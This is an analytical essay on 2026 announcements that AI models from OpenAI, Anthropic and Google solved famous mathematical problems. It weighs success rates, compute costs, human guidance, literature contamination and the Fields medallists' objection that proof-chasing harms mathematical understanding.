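The mathematicians were also impressed, with reservations. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, "without any hesitation". But he first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture, and was relieved to learn it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

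According to Bloom, people had missed it because someone had to spend serious time trying to refute a statement that Erdős believed, think other number fields worth the effort, and know enough of the relevant theory to finish. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, told Scientific American that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians. On these accounts, the model's advantages were persistence and broad knowledge, and the result is less informative about whether it could invent a new theory.

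### Ten results for about $2,000

Gowers also predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians could not easily dismiss as easier than expected. Ten weeks later, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The company described each as resolving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes a stricter description from the release: the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

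One of the model's results settles Erdős problem 183, which is about colouring the lines between points. Suppose every pair among n points is joined by a line in one of k colours. If n is large enough, some triangle must have all three sides the same colour. With two colours, the smallest n that forces such a triangle is six. The model showed that this smallest n grows faster than any exponential as k increases.

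Most of the other results were unrelated to Erdős. The model disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that an algebraic object built from any group of a certain kind determines the group. It also proved new limits on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space and on how well error-correcting codes can perform. For Ehrhart's volume conjecture, it found, in every dimension, the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. A statement about every dimension needs a general proof, so Gowers's reason for relief in May did not apply to the August results.

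People did more work after the model found its arguments than before. They worked with the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. The model then wrote each proof in Lean, and OpenAI published the code and the model's narration of its thinking. OpenAI says the mathematical arguments "were generated by our system", and its staff take responsibility for their correctness.

OpenAI's low cost estimate for the ten research papers drew attention. Companies charge for models by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. OpenAI put the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000 in total. Willison took the figure to be the cost of each problem, which would make the total $20,000 at most. Neither sum is what the work cost. OpenAI used the public price of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted only the tokens for finding the solutions,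 leaving out the manuscripts, the Lean code and the staff's time. The estimate also leaves out failures. OpenAI called the ten "a selection", and Willison pointed out that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

OpenAI's claims about the results were more restrained than those it had made in May. It referred to "systems capable of contributing to mathematical research" and asked mathematicians to put the results in context.

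### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion. The open question was whether motion that starts smooth stays smooth, or whether the speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup.

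Proving any one of four statements, labelled A to D, would settle the official Millennium problem. A and B are the claims that every suitable smooth starting motion continues smoothly forever if no outside force acts. C and D are the claims that some smooth starting motion and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, while B and D concern one whose motion repeats at regular intervals in space.

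OpenAI proved C and D. In its proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex spirals inward and stretches out "like spaghetti", as the company puts it, and the fluid's speed grows without bound. The fluid's total energy remains finite.

The outside force makes the problem more approachable, because one can start from a motion that blows up and solve the equation for the force f that would produce it. Keeping f smooth is the hard part, since the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity can become infinite at the moment of blowup and must cancel very precisely. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had already built blowups out of infinitely many layers of fluid motion, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the prize problem. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof relies heavily on their approach.

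A allows no outside force, so C is not its exact opposite. OpenAI's proof therefore settled the official problem but left open whether a fluid can break down with no outside force. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out when they write the problem, because they assumed it made no difference to blowup. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof without the force. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes their result as stronger than OpenAI's.

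### The 88-hour run

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. The model was already outperforming its predecessors on the company's benchmarks when, on 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to concern Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had made progress on a related problem. Whether OpenAI benefited from their unpublished work is disputed. OpenAI decided to evaluate its model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The model was still in training, and partway through the evaluation staff switched the agents to a version that had been trained further.

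The company applied the safeguards it uses for all "frontier model evaluations" to the run, including monitoring and isolation. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

Staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received A or B and others C or D. Whether one tries to prove or disprove a conjecture can matter a great deal. Gowers had thought a little about the unit-distance problem, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it. OpenAI had the resources to try both, so it did not have to guess which would work.

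The agents also received some easier problems, including whether the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that the equations can. The result surprised OpenAI's staff, who concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in those agents' prompts. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the others, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes took about a day and a half.

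Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to pick out the most useful insights from each group and share them with other groups. The group that found the proof had received insights this way and had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

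The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. The whole effort used about 300 billion tokens, and the announcement reported no solution to any of the other five Millennium problems then open. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. That is roughly ten thousand times Epoch AI's $300 limit per conjecture.

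The model's share of the credit depends on what counts as help. OpenAI reports that the shared insights came from the agents' own intermediate results, and it mentions no mathematical idea from its staff. But people chose the problems and added the easier one that proved decisive. They also decided when to concentrate the agents on Navier–Stokes and what the groups should learn from one another. A good research director does much the same for a team of mathematicians. The run is strong evidence of what the model and its managers can do together on a very large budget. To measure the model alone, OpenAI would have had to fix those choices in advance or leave them to the agents.

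OpenAI presented the proof as a report on "the substantial progress of our AI models" and as further evidence that "we are now in the next period of AI progress". The company does not intend to claim the $1 million prize.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind also tests its models on open problems, and it has been more forthcoming about failures. In January 2026 a team led by the company reported using its Gemini model to evaluate 700 conjectures listed as open on Bloom's website. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, according to Quanta Magazine. The company also disclosed how many problems AlphaProof Nexus attempted, which implies a success rate of under 3%, and put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. OpenAI gave no comparable count in its May and August announcements.

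When a step in one of its Lean proofs fails, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus breaks the step into smaller pieces until it has proved them all. OpenAI's model, by contrast, had to write the whole unit-distance argument in ordinary language, with no program to check each step. The Decoder, an AI news site, considers that more impressive in some ways.

Anthropic also has a system for testing its models on Erdős problems. After OpenAI's announcement in May, Anthropic staff used it to run Claude Mythos on the unit-distance problem. Isolated copies of the model worked out possible approaches, then one copy summarized them and passed the summary to further copies. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* quotes Anthropic engineer Sholto Douglas as writing that Mythos had found a "cute, simple proof". This suggests that OpenAI's model was not unique, and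 Mythos often took a different route. But Anthropic's staff already knew that the conjecture was false and that a model could show it, so they knew which problem was worth trying.

Another of Anthropic's tests began when Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 10 August 2026) reports that the model failed but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie where the hypothesis places them. Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2% by combining recent work by several number theorists with a paper from 2000.

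Anthropic describes this run, including its failures, in more detail than OpenAI gave for its May and August results. In the first attempt, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, about 1/4,000 as many as the Navier–Stokes effort used. Two mathematicians at Anthropic checked the proof, two outside experts examined the paper, and the company published detailed transcripts.

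Sumner contributed almost no mathematics. His messages were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself", and Anthropic thinks they helped, because Claude had at first expressed doubt that it could make progress. Models in Epoch AI's January pilot had sometimes given up for a similar reason. A model's result on a famous problem may therefore depend partly on whether the person running it tells it to continue when it expresses doubt or gives up.

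Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which Alpöge and Claude proved three months later. Public models have also produced results on famous conjectures. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a public model, to refute the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that any polynomial transformation that meets a certain condition can be undone by another polynomial transformation.

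### The companies' reasons

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof mainly "to inform the world about the pace of AI progress" and about what to expect from upcoming models. This reason has some merit, since the public would otherwise learn what an internal model can do only after its release. But judging the pace of progress also requires knowing what the models failed to do and how much help they had. The September announcement covers the help fairly well, listing the ways in which staff guided the agents, but it includes almost nothing about failures. It doesn't report how far the agents got on the other Millennium problems.

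A second reason is to build better tools for scientists. OpenAI linked its August results to a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. Google gives a similar reason in *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative*. The initiative offers research institutes funding and access to systems such as AlphaProof, and it aims partly to find more problems "ripe for AI-driven insights". Google also expects a "feedback loop" in which basic research and applied AI help each other. The August results fit this reason well, since many research groups could afford $2,000 in tokens once the model was released, whereas few could afford several million dollars for 10,000 agents.

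OpenAI's May announcement gives a third reason, which better explains why a company would run such tests during a model's development. It calls mathematics "a particularly clear testbed for reasoning" because the problems are precise, proofs can be checked, and a long argument works only if every part holds together. OpenAI expects the same abilities to be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine, and expects AI to take on a serious role in creative research, "most importantly AI research itself". If that is right, a hard proof is an early sign of how soon models could help to build their successors, which a developer would want to know before anyone else. In September OpenAI wrote that it would use what it learned from the new model to "guide and pace" further advances. The weak point is the assumption that ability in mathematics carries over to other fields. This is plausible,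 but none of OpenAI's three announcements reports a test of it.

The companies do not list publicity among their reasons, though they benefit from it. Quanta Magazine calls the solutions to Erdős problems "a series of PR coups" for the technology companies. Competition also affects which problems they try and when. OpenAI started its Millennium effort on the day it heard the rumour that others had succeeded. Business can affect the timing of an announcement too. Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on a Sunday night, shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, and asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about "my ability to announce" it. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that he released it that Friday, the day after the company went public.

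## What a solved conjecture says about a model's ability

When a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, people tend to infer that the model is good at solving such problems. Whether they are right depends partly on how many problems the company gave the model, including those it failed to solve. A company that announces ten solutions might have given its model 20 problems or 2,000. The announcement would look the same either way, but the model would have solved half of the problems in the first case and only one in 200 in the second.

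With enough attempts, even a weak model will probably solve a problem that its company can announce. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of solving each of 500 problems, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails on all of them is 0.995 to the power of 500, or about 8%, so it has about a 92% chance of solving at least one.

OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried to get its ten results of August 2026. theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous poster on a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500. That would be a success rate of about 2%, which the poster called "a lot less shiny" than news of a breakthrough on the only problem a model had been given. The figure is hearsay, but people had little other information until October.

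### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI released its next large set of results on 6 October, along with a rough count of attempts. The set contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 results, by the internal model OpenAI had used on Navier–Stokes. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems.

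Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, sorted the results four days later. By their count, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. Dividing each count by 4,000 gives very different success rates:

| What counts as a success | Number of results | Share of about 4,000 problems |
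|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The 9.3% is too high as a rate of solved problems because it includes partial results, such as one on the Riemann hypothesis, which the model did not prove. The 3.9% is too low because a proof can be correct before anyone has translated it into Lean. OpenAI promised in its release announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, so this rate could rise without the model solving anything new.

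The 3.9% figure is also not the rate of full solutions with Lean proofs, because some of the Lean proofs may be of special cases. If full solutions and Lean proofs overlapped as little as possible, only about 19 results would be both complete and formalized. The true overlap is almost certainly much larger, but it can't be calculated from the published percentages. The 5.9% figure is the best measure of how often the model solved the problem it received, though it relies on OpenAI's own view of what counts as a full solution.

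Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news article, gives a different figure for Lean, 162 of the 722 manuscripts (22%). But 162 is close to 42% of 372, so the site may have counted results and divided by the number of manuscripts. This would also fit the roughly 290 papers that came with Lean code, since one result often fills several papers.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one result. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the results in theoretical computer science and nearby fields, and number 102 contains several theorems that would each be famous alone. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been the basis for many claims about how well fast algorithms can approximate hard problems. Separate papers under the same number prove some of those claims directly. One such claim concerns Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the smallest set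 of points in a network that touches every link. A simple algorithm finds a set at most twice as large as necessary, and the model proved that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP. If OpenAI posed these as separate problems but counted them as one result, the model's success rate was higher than the table suggests.

Leech and colleagues also compare the October rate of 9.3% with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, for which they cite a post by Elliot Glazer on X. They don't identify the problems used for the 45% figure, so the drop isn't evidence that the model got worse or that OpenAI had exaggerated. The same model could score 45% on one list and 9% on another because the second list was harder. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the Erdős conjectures that Thomas Bloom had picked as hard and important, and it would presumably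 have done better on his full list.

### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. One of the three was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Leech and colleagues report that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at this level.

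Three withdrawals out of 722 is only 0.4%, but that was after four days, when specialists had barely begun to read. OpenAI warns in its notes, which Fortnow quotes, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The sign error also shows that mistakes in such a collection can spread. For example, the model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would undermine it too. Complete Lean proofs avoid this problem.

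The withdrawals matter less for judging the model than the choice of what counts as a success. Removing three whole results from the 372 would lower the success rate from 9.3% to 9.2%, whereas counting only full solutions lowers it to 5.9%. The withdrawals matter more to anyone who wants to use a particular theorem, because they need that proof to be right and can't tell from the average whether it is.

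### Problems that look solvable

A success rate also depends on who chose the problems and why. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician then at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's list of Erdős problems and stopped at number 339 because it seemed too straightforward to still be open. He told Scientific American that several problems on the list "kind of looked too approachable" (*Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*). Picking problems that look approachable is a sensible way to find something to work on, but a model's record on them is a poor guide to how it would do on the rest of the list.

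OpenAI's staff made a similar choice in September when they moved agents to Navier–Stokes. When people make such a choice after seeing early results, a success isn't representative of how well the model does on famous problems in general.

The October release is less open to this objection because OpenAI attempted so many problems. Some of the results are also clearly important. Leech and colleagues report apparent proofs for 90 (18%) of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. If all 500 were among the 4,000 problems OpenAI posed, the model succeeded about twice as often on them as on the rest.

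That comparison is rough, since one result can cover several problems on such a ranking. An AI may also judge importance differently from a mathematician, and important problems need not be harder than obscure ones. Still, the pattern would be odd if the model had mainly solved easy questions that nobody cared about.

Timothy Gowers has pointed out that a computer might find a counterexample by luck. This applies to only 78 of the 372 results (21%). Most of the others prove or disprove general statements.

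### Human help

People can help a model by putting hints in its prompt, steering it as it works or picking out its best answer afterwards. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI gave one prompt to one agent for most of the October results, which largely rules out steering. A prompt can still contain a hint, such as whether a conjecture is true. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can check only those for hints.

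The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved much more human help. Levent Alpöge wrote that he guided Claude through the proof, and that at some point "Claude began to leave me in awe", according to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. The proof is correct whoever had the ideas, but as a test result it reflects the joint work of an expert and a model, and nobody knows how far Claude would have got with a less able partner. Jarred Sumner's attempt is a partial comparison, since Claude had little more than encouragement and did not prove the hypothesis. But that attempt took place three months earlier, perhaps with a different version of Claude, so Alpöge's guidance may not explain all of the difference.

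VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) generalizes from November's results to claim that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Humans have set the agenda for nearly every result so far, but the claim about strategies fits the Riemann proof better than the October release, where most of the work followed from a single prompt.

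Picking the best answer can take a lot of human work even when nobody steers the model. The Sociable reports that in the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. Daniel Litt estimated in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that all the models together had solved "maybe eight". They had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", which someone had to read to find the good proofs. Lean now does much of this sorting for proofs that a model can formalize, so the labour is less of a limit in mathematics than it was in February.

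### Computing power

OpenAI estimates that the average October result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service at the time. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. The Navier–Stokes run had cost millions of dollars, so a sceptic could reasonably have attributed its success to scale, but the October results are much harder to dismiss that way.

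The three-hour average covers only successful attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts took as long as a successful one, the model used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each published result. Leech and colleagues' estimate would put the cost at about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the model might stop early on a hopeless problem or run until it reached a limit. The top of the range is close to the roughly $10,000 per solution in Epoch AI's first run of its Erdős benchmark, where the budget covered every attempt.

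An average can also hide large differences between results. OpenAI said the most famous result in the release, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more than three hours of computing. Nothing OpenAI has published supports the claim that its model can make historic progress on the Riemann hypothesis in an afternoon for under $1,000, but a reader who applied the three-hour average to this result would conclude that it can.

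Comparisons between companies have the same weakness unless their models had equal budgets or there is a record of how each model's success rate rises with its budget.

### Difficulty

A benchmark's designers can estimate how hard a question is from how many people answer it correctly. An open problem has no such record, so people usually judge its difficulty by how long it has been open and who has tried it. Neither is reliable. A problem may have stayed open because generations of experts failed to solve it, or because nobody had worked on it for long.

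Even experts who have read a proof can disagree about how impressive it is. The Riemann hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have real part 1/2. Their real parts are known to lie between 0 and 1, but before October nobody had excluded zeros from any vertical strip inside that region, however thin. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about real part 1/2, none has real part below 1/8 either, so the proof excludes a quarter of the region.

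The theorem also limits how irregular the primes can be. The number of primes below x differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to roughly x^(1/2). When x is 10^16, the two bounds are about 10^14 and 10^8.

The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote of this result, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". The number theorist Frank Calegari called it "a very strong intermediate result", and wrote that nobody had imagined a proof of it that did not also prove the full hypothesis. But Leech and colleagues quote a commentator who found "nothing much" original in the proof. By the paper's own account, its contribution was to make two existing methods compatible. These judgments can all be right, because a theorem can be important even if its proof is not novel. If the proof mainly combines known methods, it is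 good evidence that the model can carry out a very long and difficult argument, but weaker evidence that it can invent a method.

A conjecture's difficulty also depends on the approach used to solve it. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm that can tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists, but they did not know whether one existed for solutions in fractions. The two questions differ because some equations, such as 2x = 1, have a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers.

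One way to settle the question for fractions would be to find a formula, built from equations, that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. An algorithm for fractions would then also solve the problem for whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody could find such a formula, and the problem was reputed to be extremely hard. The model proved in 62 pages, without using one, that there is no algorithm for fractions either. Perhaps the problem was always easier than it looked, and experts had judged it by the difficulty of one approach. Even so, the model had to find an approach that nobody else had found.

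### Comparison with people

Nobody has given the same 4,000 problems to mathematicians with the same amount of time, so there is no human score to compare with the 9.3%. On the MATH benchmark, by contrast, a PhD student's score of 40% gave readers some sense of scale.

A fair comparison between the model and mathematicians would be hard to set up. A mathematician usually knows one or two areas well, whereas the October problems range from number theory to quantum computing. A single expert with three hours per problem would probably solve almost none of them, so that comparison makes the model look superhuman. The profession as a whole had unlimited time and had also solved none, since the list included only open problems. But comparing the model with the whole profession doesn't account for how few people had worked on many of these problems, and it leaves out every problem that mathematicians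 had already solved.

Mathematicians also publish what they proved and leave out the months spent on things that didn't work. Universities hire people on the strength of their publication lists, so by that standard, a company that announces only its successes is behaving normally. But universities can also check references, interview candidates and watch them work. Outsiders can do none of this with an internal model, so they have to rely much more on the company's announcements.

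When a person proves a hard theorem, others can infer a lot about what else that person can do. Someone who can prove a result worthy of a Fields Medal can almost certainly also explain calculus to a student or spot a bad assumption in a colleague's plan, because these skills tend to occur together in people. Nobody has established that the same is true of AI models. Kontorovich's comparison is fair as a measure of the theorem, but the usual inferences about a Fields Medalist may not apply to a model.

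### Answers already in the literature

Sawhney had chosen problem 339 because it looked easy. It looked easy because someone had already solved it, and when he asked ChatGPT, it pointed him to the paper containing the solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine more Erdős problems and partial solutions to another 11.

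The exercise showed that ChatGPT was very good at searching the literature, but the results could easily have been mistaken for ten new theorems because the list had marked all these problems as open. Literature search is also useful. Some solutions are almost impossible for people to find because the papers containing them never mention Erdős. Google's Gemini found the answer to problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose author had not realized that the remark solved the problem.

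The number of Erdős problems "solved with AI" depends on what the phrase means. By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 of them into the solved column, according to a page Terence Tao started. Most of that help was literature search. In many other cases, models combined existing theorems into new or better solutions, often in conversation with a mathematician. Scientific American counted at least two problems for which a model found an original, valid proof with little human input.

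Even people who try hard to keep answers away from models sometimes fail. The organizers of First Proof had tested their questions on models to make sure that no solution was available. Soon after the launch, someone found a partial proof for one question in an archived copy of Martin Hairer's personal website. Hairer, the Fields medalist who had contributed the question, had forgotten that the proof was there.

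This threat is smaller for the most famous problems. If the literature contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, someone would very probably have noticed. For an obscure problem, the only safeguard is a careful search, which AI models now do better than most people.

### What one solution proves

A verified solution shows that a particular model, with a particular prompt, budget and whatever human help it had, produced a correct argument that nobody had produced before. This remains true however many other attempts failed. The solution sets a lower bound on what the model can do with that help. A model that fails may still succeed on another try or with a larger budget, so a failure doesn't set an upper bound.

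The lower bound is enough for some purposes. A government worried that a model could break a widely used cipher should be concerned even if the model would succeed only once in 1,000 attempts, because an attacker can keep trying and will know when an attempt works. But a mathematician deciding whether to spend $1,000 on a problem needs to know the success rate. An employer considering a model for unsupervised research also needs to know how often it is wrong without showing doubt.

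The October release supports more than a lower bound on the model's ability. The results cover many areas of mathematics, so they are hard to attribute to one fortunate idea. A new problem picked the way OpenAI picked its 4,000 would have roughly a 6% chance of being fully solved. With so many attempts, random variation would move that figure by less than half a percentage point. The larger uncertainty is whether the new problem resembles the old ones, and a mathematician who brings a single problem to a model has no easy way to tell.

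### Whether mathematical ability carries over

People disagree most about what mathematical success implies outside mathematics. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Guardian argued in an editorial that the ability behind the proof was more worrying than the proof. According to 凤凰网's *AI协助证明黎曼猜想后，《卫报》警告更大的危险可能尚未公开* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, the newspaper's main example was encryption, which protects banking and private communication by relying on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. The Bank of England had warned that unreleased models might already be able to break the mathematics behind cybersecurity. Marcus du Sautoy, a mathematician at Oxford, wondered whether such a breakthrough had already happened without the public knowing. Williams also treated the Riemann proof as an early warning of dangerous capabilities.

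This argument doesn't require a model to be generally intelligent, because codebreaking is largely mathematics, and skill at one plausibly means some skill at the other. The editorial also pointed out that companies decide which of their discoveries to publish, and that most countries lack independent experts who could assess the risks. A famous proof is therefore valuable evidence, because it is one of the few things outsiders can check about a model they cannot use.

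Others drew much broader conclusions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned two days after the proof's release that superintelligence was arriving soon. Giella reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The Guardian editorial recalled the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine that could design a machine more intelligent than itself, which could then do the same. If AI can do original research in the subjects that its own development depends on, the editorial argued, that development may no longer need people.

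Wang may be right about where AI is heading, but the Riemann proof is evidence about one field and only weak evidence about "every field". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

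One plausible reason for such a gap is that when a computer can check an answer, a company can let a model try thousands of times, keep what works and train the model on it. This is harder to do for a business strategy or a government policy, because judging the result may take years and people may never agree on it. A commenter in *openai claims imo gold medal*, a 2025 forum discussion, accepted that OpenAI's model had performed at roughly the claimed level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but asked "since when are math proofs" good examples of tasks that are hard to verify. That point is stronger now that models can write research-level proofs in Lean.

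Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* lists three open-ended mathematical activities that its tests could not measure: making interesting conjectures, generalizing existing results, and applying a technique from one field to an apparently unrelated one. Tests on open problems have since provided evidence about the third, notably when OpenAI's model applied number theory to the unit-distance problem. They have provided much less evidence about making conjectures, because people supply the question in nearly all these tests.

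The gap is therefore a good reason to doubt that a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can also run a company or choose a promising research programme. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the model is dangerous, because many dangerous tasks are easy to check. An attacker knows at once whether a stolen message has become readable or whether a piece of malicious code works. Some AI research is also easy to check, and some is not. A computer can measure whether a change makes a training program faster, but people still have to judge which lines of research are worth years of work. Mathematical results are better evidence that models can automate the work a computer can check than the work that needs human judgement.

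## The objection that proof is not the goal of mathematics

Many mathematicians would object to testing models on famous conjectures even if the results measured ability perfectly, because they think the testing harms mathematics. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argued this in a joint declaration. Tao, who signed it, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed ten weeks later and is the hardest case for both their argument and the replies to it.

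### The Fields medallists' argument

The medallists do not oppose AI in mathematics, and they think it could speed up real study and understanding. They object to "the push by AI companies to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark". Their reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. The main goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding. Solving problems is a tool for reaching that goal and a proxy for it, meaning something people can measure in its place.
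2. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, so famous problems were good landmarks for measuring progress.
3. AI systems can now produce solutions directly, and companies often announce them in a rush, before anyone has isolated the new ideas or connected them to earlier work.
4. Producing "true/false" answers faster and faster could destroy the ground in which new ideas grow.
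5. Ideas stay alive only if mathematicians study them, simplify them and pass them on to students. If nobody does this for the ideas in AI proofs, the chain that carries ideas and skills from one mathematician to the next breaks.

They conclude that the companies' push is detrimental to mathematics and to mathematicians.

The first premise is a value judgement, so no experiment can test it, but it is older than the medallists' argument. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) traces it to an essay by the Fields medallist Bill Thurston, who thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute also says that a proof about Navier–Stokes would matter because it gives understanding as well as certainty.

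The signatories wrote the declaration in about a week, and Tao regretted that they had no time to consult more widely. His signature surprised people. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a group critical of the AI companies, launched the same week, though its founders had begun work before the Navier–Stokes news.

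### When a measure becomes a target

The medallists' worry is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. Exam scores, for example, show what pupils know as long as pupils prepare by learning the subject. If a school drills them on past papers instead, scores can rise while knowledge stays the same, which makes the scores a worse measure. If the drilling also takes time away from teaching, the pupils will know less. Mathematics could likewise end up with a worse measure without any loss of knowledge.

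Proof used to come with understanding because, as the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) point out in *After Math*, nobody could produce an enormously complicated proof without first grasping some of the ideas that make the theorem true. They distinguish a logical proof, whose steps a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp, explain and use to make further progress. In their view, a real solution needs both, and OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes was only an answer, not yet a solution, when they wrote four days after its release.

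Proofs did not always bring understanding. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map, and many mathematicians complained that they had learned little from it. So the medallists overstate slightly when they call a solution "a certain sign" of new insights. But such proofs were rare, and people still devised the strategies behind them.

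Understanding without proof causes trouble too. De Toffoli and Duede give the example of Thurston's own work on three-dimensional spaces, a major insight that he published without complete proofs. Two critics argued in 1993 that this work had become an obstacle for other researchers.

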